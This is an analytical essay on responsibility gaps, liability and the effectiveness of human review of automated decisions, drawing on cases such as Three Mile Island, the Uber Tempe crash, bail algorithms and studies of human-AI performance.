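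Other critics dispute the premise about unpredictability. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for risks they knowingly take. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise say that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for deploying an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians. Similarly, people do not excuse a driver who runs red lights just because the driver did not know whom the car would hit.

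This reply closes the gap for reckless decisions, which may well be the most important ones, but not for reasonable decisions that turn out badly. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians on one mission in 1,000, and the only alternative does so on one in 5,000. A commander who picks the autonomous weapon for convenience exposes civilians to five times the risk and deserves blame if they die. If the figures are reversed, the autonomous weapon is the careful choice, but civilians will eventually die after a decision that nobody could fairly criticise. The reply also requires the commander to have accurate figures for how the weapon behaves now.

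Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by arguing that the chain of command already divides responsibility among many people. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of high office. This person would resemble the British duty holder, but would not be required to have adequate control. An officer can promise to give explanations, or to resign if the machine kills the wrong people, but it is much less clear that anyone can volunteer to be at fault for something unforeseeable.

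### Whether the gap matters

Bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable care, and people still build them. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think AI should meet a similar standard. They think society may accept some blameless accidents if it keeps both the total risk and the risk to each person low, and sets the tolerance for failure as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet established what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers alone should not decide it. They point out that courts have moved away from letting doctors' opinions alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

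Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic about AI and asks those who worry about gaps to say when they arise and why they matter. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is true if "gap" means that something that ought to be there is missing. But Königs could drop the word and still ask what is so bad about a harm that nobody is to blame for.

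Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and that their victims are less likely to receive compensation. These practical problems are serious and are reasons to improve incentives and compensation, but they do not show that anybody deserved blame.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and whoever decides has to live with that. Handing the choice to a machine could spare people this burden. Danaher can accept all of Matthias's premises, because he disputes only that the resulting gaps are always bad.

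The argument is appealing for a hospital with one bed and two equally sick patients. It hardly fits the claimant's unpaid rent, because a mistake that a few more minutes of checking could have prevented is not a tragic choice. Even the hospital would have to choose the software and defend its rule to the patient's family, so the argument justifies welcoming, at most, a gap in culpability. People may also keep looking for someone to blame. The Accountability Horizon cites experimental evidence from Noh that laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and the AI involved, and Danaher warned in 2016 that the wish to blame someone could produce scapegoats, with the operator an obvious candidate.

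### Paying without blaming

The claimant with the unpaid rent may care more about the money than about blame, and a court can award money without finding anyone at fault. Under strict liability, the claimant need only show that the system caused a loss for which the law makes the defendant pay, without proving the breach of duty that a negligence claim requires. A legislature might make the agency liable because the agency benefits from the software, can spread the cost, and is easier to find than a subcontractor's programmer. Product liability law partly works this way, although it is harder to apply to systems that change after sale.

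Matthias's argument does not apply to strict liability, because his first premise is about deserving blame and the agency can owe money without deserving blame. Strict liability can also change behaviour. If the agency had to pay £25 for every honest claimant whose payment it paused, its 400 or more wrongful pauses would cost at least £10,000 a day. The manager would then have a good reason to flag fewer claims, even if no court found anyone at fault.

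Legal liability has limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a rich company can afford to pay, and that liability does not cover risky conduct that happens to cause no provable harm. Goetze (2022) calls legal liability a workaround that leaves the conceptual problem unsolved. He proposes vicarious responsibility, in which people take responsibility for a machine's behaviour without being to blame for it. Dog owners do something similar when a storm blows down their fence and they apologise because their dog got out and ruined a neighbour's flowerbed.

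The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people often confuse liability with responsibility. Either can exist without the other. A manager who picked 500 flags a day without asking how many would be wrong may deserve blame even after the agency has compensated every claimant in full. A manager who tested several numbers and chose the one that did least harm might deserve no blame, but the agency would still owe the claimants their £25.

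## The view that human review is often a formality

Critics of human review argue that adding a person to an automated process can make accountability worse. Suppose the claimant whose payment stopped on Monday complains, and the agency truthfully replies that an officer reviewed the claim. The complaint becomes harder to pursue, because the dispute is now about whether the officer was careful enough in 4.8 minutes instead of about the software or the manager who chose 500 flags a day. The critics think this happens often, and that without a reviewer, questions would at least go to the people who chose the process.

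### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that engineers automating factories and cockpits often regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to design systems that didn't need them. But the engineers could automate only the tasks they knew how to specify, so operators still had to do the rest, which usually meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

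Taking over is hard because the operator no longer gets the practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice keeps overshooting. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn those skills. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Some used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

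Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious point would apply even to an alert and well-practised operator. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The person cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what standard the person should use.

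Not all of this applies to the benefits officer, who reads one file at a time and finds that at least four in five flags are wrong. Mistakes are too common in those files for the vigilance problem to arise. It would arise for a colleague who had to search the 9,500 unflagged claims for the 20 that are fraudulent, which is one in 475.

### Blame for the nearest operator

When such an arrangement fails, the human operator is often the first to be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technological system.

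One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct reading of a crucial water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. So they thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

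Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. An Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that people concentrated on those who were last at the controls and paid much less attention to the designers, managers and regulators who had left the operators with bad information.

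A moral crumple zone can arise without anyone planning it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a related wrong, agency laundering, in which someone uses a technology to obscure their responsibility for a bad result and so avoids having to account for it. This reverses Elish's cases, in which a person takes blame that would otherwise fall on the machine. The benefits agency could shift blame in both directions, by telling the claimant that the computer flagged the claim and telling parliament that an officer approved the decision.

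### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

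The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to alert the driver during that second. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

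Volvo built the car with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The driver, however, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

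The investigators concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. They also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to address the complacency that automation produces had contributed. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car so that it could get more cars on the road. It had no dedicated safety manager. It rarely checked its footage of drivers, yet within a year the footage had shown 18 of them breaking the ban on phones. Other factors the investigators listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

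Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

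The case only partly fits Elish's description. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the driver had a clear view and a working brake pedal, and she was breaking a rule she knew about. It is fair to blame her, but her guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility for relying on one person to do something people are known to do badly. She was convicted of a crime, though she had no say over the braking software, the staffing or the camera checks.

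### Telling a reviewer from a rubber stamp

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a process quasi-automated if people rubber-stamp decisions that are otherwise fully automated. One of his examples is software that picks out air passengers for police to search. An officer can in theory ignore a suggestion, but this is unlikely, partly because the police use each search to test whether the software is targeting the right people. The officer is still personally liable for a mistake, but Wagner found no framework for holding the developers liable.

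Nominal human review can also weaken legal protection, because an organisation may add it to escape the data-protection rules on solely automated decisions. European regulators have tried to prevent this by insisting that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. He asks how much time reviewers have, how well qualified they are, and how much support they receive, which matters for people who look at disturbing images all day. He also asks whether the system was designed to serve reviewers or they must adapt to it, whether they have access to all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change a decision and regularly use it. The last criterion is liability. The more liability a reviewer carries, the more Wagner suspects that the organisation put the reviewer there to take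 the blame.

This suspicion conflicts with the official view, which treats a clearly responsible person as a safeguard. Surgeons carry heavy liability but also have a lot of control, so liability is a warning sign mainly when the other criteria show that control is missing.

The rate at which reviewers override the software also means little until someone independently measures how often the software is wrong. Most of the benefit pauses are wrong, so an officer who lifted one in ten would be overriding the software regularly but leaving most of the wrongful pauses in place. If the software's flags were right 99 times in 100, a perfect officer would lift only one pause in 100 and would seem to be approving them automatically.

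### Forty-one policies

Governments have made human review a central safeguard without much evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposed laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions. Another 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the term precisely.

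Green's first criticism is that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, but he also describes American judges who frequently overrode a risk-assessment tool's recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Their review was more than a formality, but it still made the outcomes worse.

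Green's second criticism is that human oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable and moves the blame down to front-line staff. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing so long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

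Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief and the suppliers had far more influence over whether officers used such a system at all.

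Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to justify using an algorithm before relying on oversight to make it safe. An agency would first have to show in writing that the use should not be banned outright, that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can, first from laypeople and then from the staff who would do the job. It would have to publish its case and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

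This goes further than the British duty-holder rule, which depends on one person being satisfied. But an agency that wants the software still has an incentive to design an experiment that makes it look good, and a council may lack the expertise to notice.

### Repairable and built-in faults

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these examples show bad management, which organisations can correct. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what options, data and time reviewers receive, all of which an employer can change. Wagner (2019) predicts that companies might give reviewers more time, training and authority if the law stopped treating nominal reviewers as a shield. There is some evidence that review can work. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green also cites studies in which people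 did better when they made their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's.

Bainbridge also proposed remedies, such as letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or having the computer work in a way that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. But simulators cannot prepare operators for faults that nobody has thought of, and some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond. She wrote that the process should not be built if there is no reliable automatic response to these fast failures and their consequences would be unacceptable.

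After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and rewrote its own software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This improvement came from depending less on the driver, so it is not evidence that drivers had become good at watching. Uber resumed testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, which made the driver's job easier.

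An agency could find out which faults in its review process it can fix by planting known mistakes among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could then give some reviewers more time, fuller files or a chance to decide before seeing the software's answer. If those reviewers catch many more mistakes, the working conditions were at fault. If skilled reviewers with complete files and no deadline still cannot tell the software's mistakes from its correct decisions, they face Bainbridge's impossible task, and hiring more reviewers will not help.

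The trial would need to last months, because attention may fade once the novelty has gone, and it would need a realistic number of mistakes. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it. If an agency's software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and five officers together review 500 a day, they will meet one mistake every two days and need 200 working days to meet 100.

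The agency must also count the correct decisions that the officers overturn. If they catch 60 of those 100 mistakes but overturn one in 500 of the 99,900 correct decisions, they remove 60 errors and add about 200, so the claimants would have been better off without the review.

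## The view that results matter more than human involvement

To people who care mainly about results, an agency whose reviewers add 200 errors while removing 60 should obviously stop the review. The claimant wants the right decision before the rent is due on Wednesday, and knowing that a person made the wrong one is little comfort. On this view, whether human involvement is worth paying for depends on whether it makes decisions better or worse.

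### The cost of a signature

People made bad decisions long before they had software. They can be slow. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. People can also be biased, as Green's evidence on Black defendants showed. And they are often opaque. A judge, for example, can sincerely give one reason for a decision that had another cause.

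Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this argument for medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI working alone is likely to do better than doctors, whether or not they use AI, at mental tasks such as diagnosing and prescribing. Once AI is consistently better, they write, keeping people in the loop to correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". According to Medical Economics, their reasons are that experts tend to distrust algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and that doctors lose skills they no longer practise. Epocrates reports that they make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health,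 and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

If human review makes diagnoses less accurate, a rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis harms patients. Suppose a hospital's software misdiagnoses 4 patients in 100, and review by doctors raises that to 6. Among 5,000 patients, the rule causes 100 extra misdiagnoses.

Defenders of this view can keep human control by applying it earlier, with people setting the goals and limits and testing the system before anyone relies on it. The British ministry does this for a ship under missile attack. Medicine already controls doctors in roughly the same way. They pass examinations and get a licence, and after that no senior colleague approves each prescription. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration considered assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as doctors are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their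 role in the age of AI* (2026). The American Medical Association insists that doctors must stay in the loop, and its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His question is fair, but what patients want doesn't settle who would treat them better.

### People and software together

The claim that adding a person lowers accuracy rests largely on one study. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of person and software did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gap was 0.23, measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. The combinations did better than people working alone, by 0.64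 on the same measure.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the software, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the software was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment found both effects with software that was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the software, which was worse than the software alone. At identifying birds in photographs, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the software. Showing people the software's explanations or its level of confidence made no significant difference.

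The losses came in tasks where people choose from a fixed set of options (-0.27), much as the benefits officer does. For tasks such as writing or drawing, the estimate was a gain of 0.19, though that could be due to chance.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the software advised and a person made the final decision. The finding therefore applies to human review, as the critics of the signature want, but it provides little evidence about other ways of sharing the work, because only three of the experiments assigned people and software separate parts of a task in advance.

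### Judges who overruled the score

Most people in such experiments have little at stake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) examines decisions by real bail judges in a large American city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. The judges often overrode its recommendations.

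It is hard to tell whether the judges were right, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate these missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge did not look worse merely for preferring to release more people.

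Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random overrides would have. On average the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made good use of information the algorithm did not have, such as a defendant's mental health or lack of money. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail.

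The successful 10 per cent of judges weaken the case for automating bail completely. But they are hard to pick out in advance, since their experience, demographics and politics were much the same as their colleagues'. The main difference was that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To rely on only these judges' overrides, a court would have to track every judge's results for years and then tell most of them to stop overriding.

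### The pattern with newer models

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated it for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people working alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents also did the searching and reading, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

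The medical evidence is mostly similar. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) covered 8,723 judgements in six clinical settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. The paper also cites a coding benchmark with the opposite result, where an AI agent alone solved under 1 per cent of the problems, people alone solved 19 per cent and the two together solved 31 per cent. This fits the 2024 split, since people did much better than the AI when each worked alone.

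Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied why combining human and AI answers improves accuracy so little. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for a system that chose between the model's answer and the people's by comparing their confidence. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so a system that always chose correctly could have gained almost nine percentage points. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in choosing between the answers. Experts might have corrected more of the model's mistakes.

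Better working methods can close much of the gap between doctors using AI and AI working alone. In an early trial listed in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), doctors scored 74 per cent on diagnostic cases without AI and 76 per cent with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors the same cases and a version of GPT-4 with new instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed a case, and the AI then set out where they disagreed and criticised both analyses. Doctors scored 75 per cent without the AI, 82 per cent when they answered before seeing its analysis, and 85 per cent when they saw its analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, a lead that may be due to chance.

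Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis still lowered the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 8 per cent of cases. The AI also tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses, which makes it less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of cases, its own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first.

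The premise holds fairly well where the software is already better than the person who decides whether to accept its complete answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5-mini are far behind the best models of December 2026, and as models improve, they will probably outperform people at more tasks.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

People who put results first should want evidence from real patients, but most of the medical evidence comes from written cases or actors. The physician Sumant Ranji makes this objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, citing a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The AI in that trial only advised clinicians. It might have done better alone, but its scores on written cases can't show whether real patients would have fared better that way.

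Averages also hide rare disasters. Suppose the agency's caseworkers wrongly stop 300 payments a day. Its software wrongly stops 100, except on one day a year when a fault makes it stop all 10,000, including 9,900 to honest claimants. Over 250 working days, the caseworkers wrongly stop 75,000 payments and the software 34,800. The software does less than half the damage, but no food bank or telephone line could cope with 9,900 honest claimants losing their payments on the same day. Medicine has a similar problem. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a test of 31 language models in which the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. Safety was only moderately related to how well the models did on other tests, so the model that scores best on those may not be the safest.

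Defenders can answer that a good measure of results would fully count the harm from disasters, and that the agency could cap how many payments the software may stop in a day. They can add that people cause disasters too. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all pointed to the same place, so he authorised his men to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat, where a child crouching by a road may be hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. His story is good evidence that a person can take responsibility for a terrible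 mistake, but much weaker evidence that people make fewer such mistakes than machines do.

Testing for rare errors takes many cases. To be 95 per cent confident that a grave error happens less than once in 10,000 decisions, a tester needs about 30,000 decisions in a row without one. The benefits agency handles that many claims in three days, though it would still have to find out the right answer to each. No army can stage 30,000 realistic street battles, so the argument from results is much easier to make for benefits than for war.

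An agency may also owe a claimant reasons for a refusal. Software that is right more often than the staff is worth using for that reason, but its accuracy doesn't explain why this claim failed. Defenders reply that human reasons are less reliable than they sound, since no judge would write down that a stranger's arrest had influenced a ruling. An agency can rerun its software with one fact changed to see whether the answer changes, and a person who didn't approve the original decision can hear the appeal. This is a reasonable answer if the appeal comes quickly and the agency can undo the harm, but the claimant would need a hearing by Tuesday, and no appeal can undo a death in an air strike.

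An accuracy rate also doesn't measure which errors are worse. If 80 of the agency's 500 daily flags catch fraud, the software wrongly pauses 420 honest claims and misses 20 fraudulent ones. That is 440 mistakes a day, so it is right about 95.6 per cent of claims. Software that never flagged a claim would make only 100 mistakes and be right about 99 per cent. The agency prefers the less accurate system because it thinks missing a fraud is worse than pausing an honest claim. To accept 420 wrongful pauses in exchange for catching 80 frauds, it must think missing a fraud is more than five times as bad.

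Defenders agree that people have to make this choice, but they would rather a manager or minister made it once, in public, than have five officers make it privately all day. This is probably their best answer. The bail study makes a similar division, comparing skill at prediction while leaving the release rate to the judges. In practice, prediction is hard to separate from the choice of release rate. In a natural experiment, the economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, apparently because judges expected less blame if things went wrong. Whoever decides which scores lead to a lenient recommendation therefore sets part of the court's bail policy.

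### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies had a similar disagreement in November 2026, about systems far more capable than a bail algorithm. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think people will hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February for letting AI take over life-and-death decisions. Amodei has also said, however, that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

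Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

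Both sides say they want people to stay in charge of society, so they differ less than the headlines suggested. Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to a cancer drug or a parliament but much harder to apply to bail, because software could handle the whole decision as a task, yet jailing someone before trial is also an act of government.

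## Whether a person decides when software chooses what they see

A judge who makes the final decision on bail can weigh only what is in the file, and software increasingly determines what the file contains. The four views differ on how much this matters. An official who believes that people always remain responsible will make someone responsible for the filter. Someone who expects responsibility gaps will object that it is unfair to blame a judge for overlooking a fact the software left out. Critics of human review will say that the important choice was made before the judge opened the file, and people who care mainly about results will ask whether the filter picks the right facts. Much depends on what a person can still notice after the software has filtered the information.

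### From the sensor to the screen

Filtering starts with collection, when someone decides what data the system will have. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Clearview AI, which has offered its facial recognition to Ukraine and says it has 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. An analyst who gets no match for a stranger can't tell whether the stranger has no connection to the Russian army or just never posted a photograph.

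The system then selects from the data it has. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars, ship transponders and social media, and according to Palantir it can notify operators when the data meet conditions that users have defined. An event just outside those conditions produces no alert, so operators can't tell from the lack of an alert whether nothing happened or someone defined the conditions badly.

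Ranking can keep people from seeing items even though it removes nothing from the list. A recruiter with time to read only the top 50 of 1,000 applications will never open the 51st, and won't know whether it scored slightly or far below the 50th.

Summaries remove detail from the items that get through. If a language model condenses a claimant's letter to "new address, no payslip", the officer cannot notice that the letter also explained why the payslip was late. The display then shows some of the remaining detail in large type and puts some two clicks away. An officer could find all of that remaining detail, but probably won't with 4.8 minutes per file.

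A recommendation is usually the last step and the easiest to see, which may be why arguments about human control concentrate on it. Once officers have read "likely fraud", they can no longer find out what they would have thought without it. They can still disagree with the recommendation, but they can't consider a record that the software didn't show them.

### What perfect review can reach

If benefits officers never made a mistake, they would uphold the day's 80 correct flags, clear all 420 honest claimants who were flagged, and cut the agency's errors from 440 to 20. The remaining 20 errors are fraudulent claims that no officer opens.

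Even that assumes the files contain what the officers need. Suppose the document that would clear the claimant is in another department's database in 100 of the 420 honest cases, and the software doesn't display it. The officers can then correct at most 320 wrongful pauses, and 120 errors remain however careful they are. They may also feel sure about the 100 they got wrong, because everything on the screen supported the pause.

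The agency could not see the problem in its own statistics. It can calculate from the officers' verdicts that 16 per cent of the software's flags are right. To calculate that the software catches 80 per cent of frauds, it would also need to know how many the software missed, and people who get away with fraud have no reason to report it.

So the officers do decide something, but less than the phrase "an officer reviews every suspicious claim" implies. It is fair to question an officer who upheld a pause with the payslip on the screen. Whoever set the threshold and designed the file should answer questions about the 20 frauds or the document in the other database.

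### How advice changes a judgement

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, connect this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the habit of making the best story one can from the information at hand and treating the rest as if it did not exist. They apply the idea to the target lists that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza, where the names were easy to see but a reason to reject one took effort to find.

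They also describe anchoring, in which a starting point pulls later judgements towards it. An officer who sees a fraud score of 90 may settle on 70 after reading the file, when without the score they would have settled on 20. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, is more serious, because the officer upholds the pause even though the payslip is in the file. The officer may have a selfish reason to do so. Amoroso and colleagues point out that people who override a system take the blame if they are wrong, while people who follow it can blame the AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

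How often people rely too much on automated advice depends on who they are and what else they know. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify ten aircraft as belonging to their own armed forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. The aircraft's features were partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds, the person then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

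People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI therefore seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. The 16 per cent estimate is less reliable than it looks because very few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

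Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it includes people who rightly gave up a wrong answer for correct advice and misses people who already agreed with wrong advice. The experiment is better evidence about when people listen to advice. Participants listened more when the aircraft was harder to see, and slightly less for each practice aircraft they had got right. They switched most often for a human if the adviser had finished testing, but for an AI if it was still in training.

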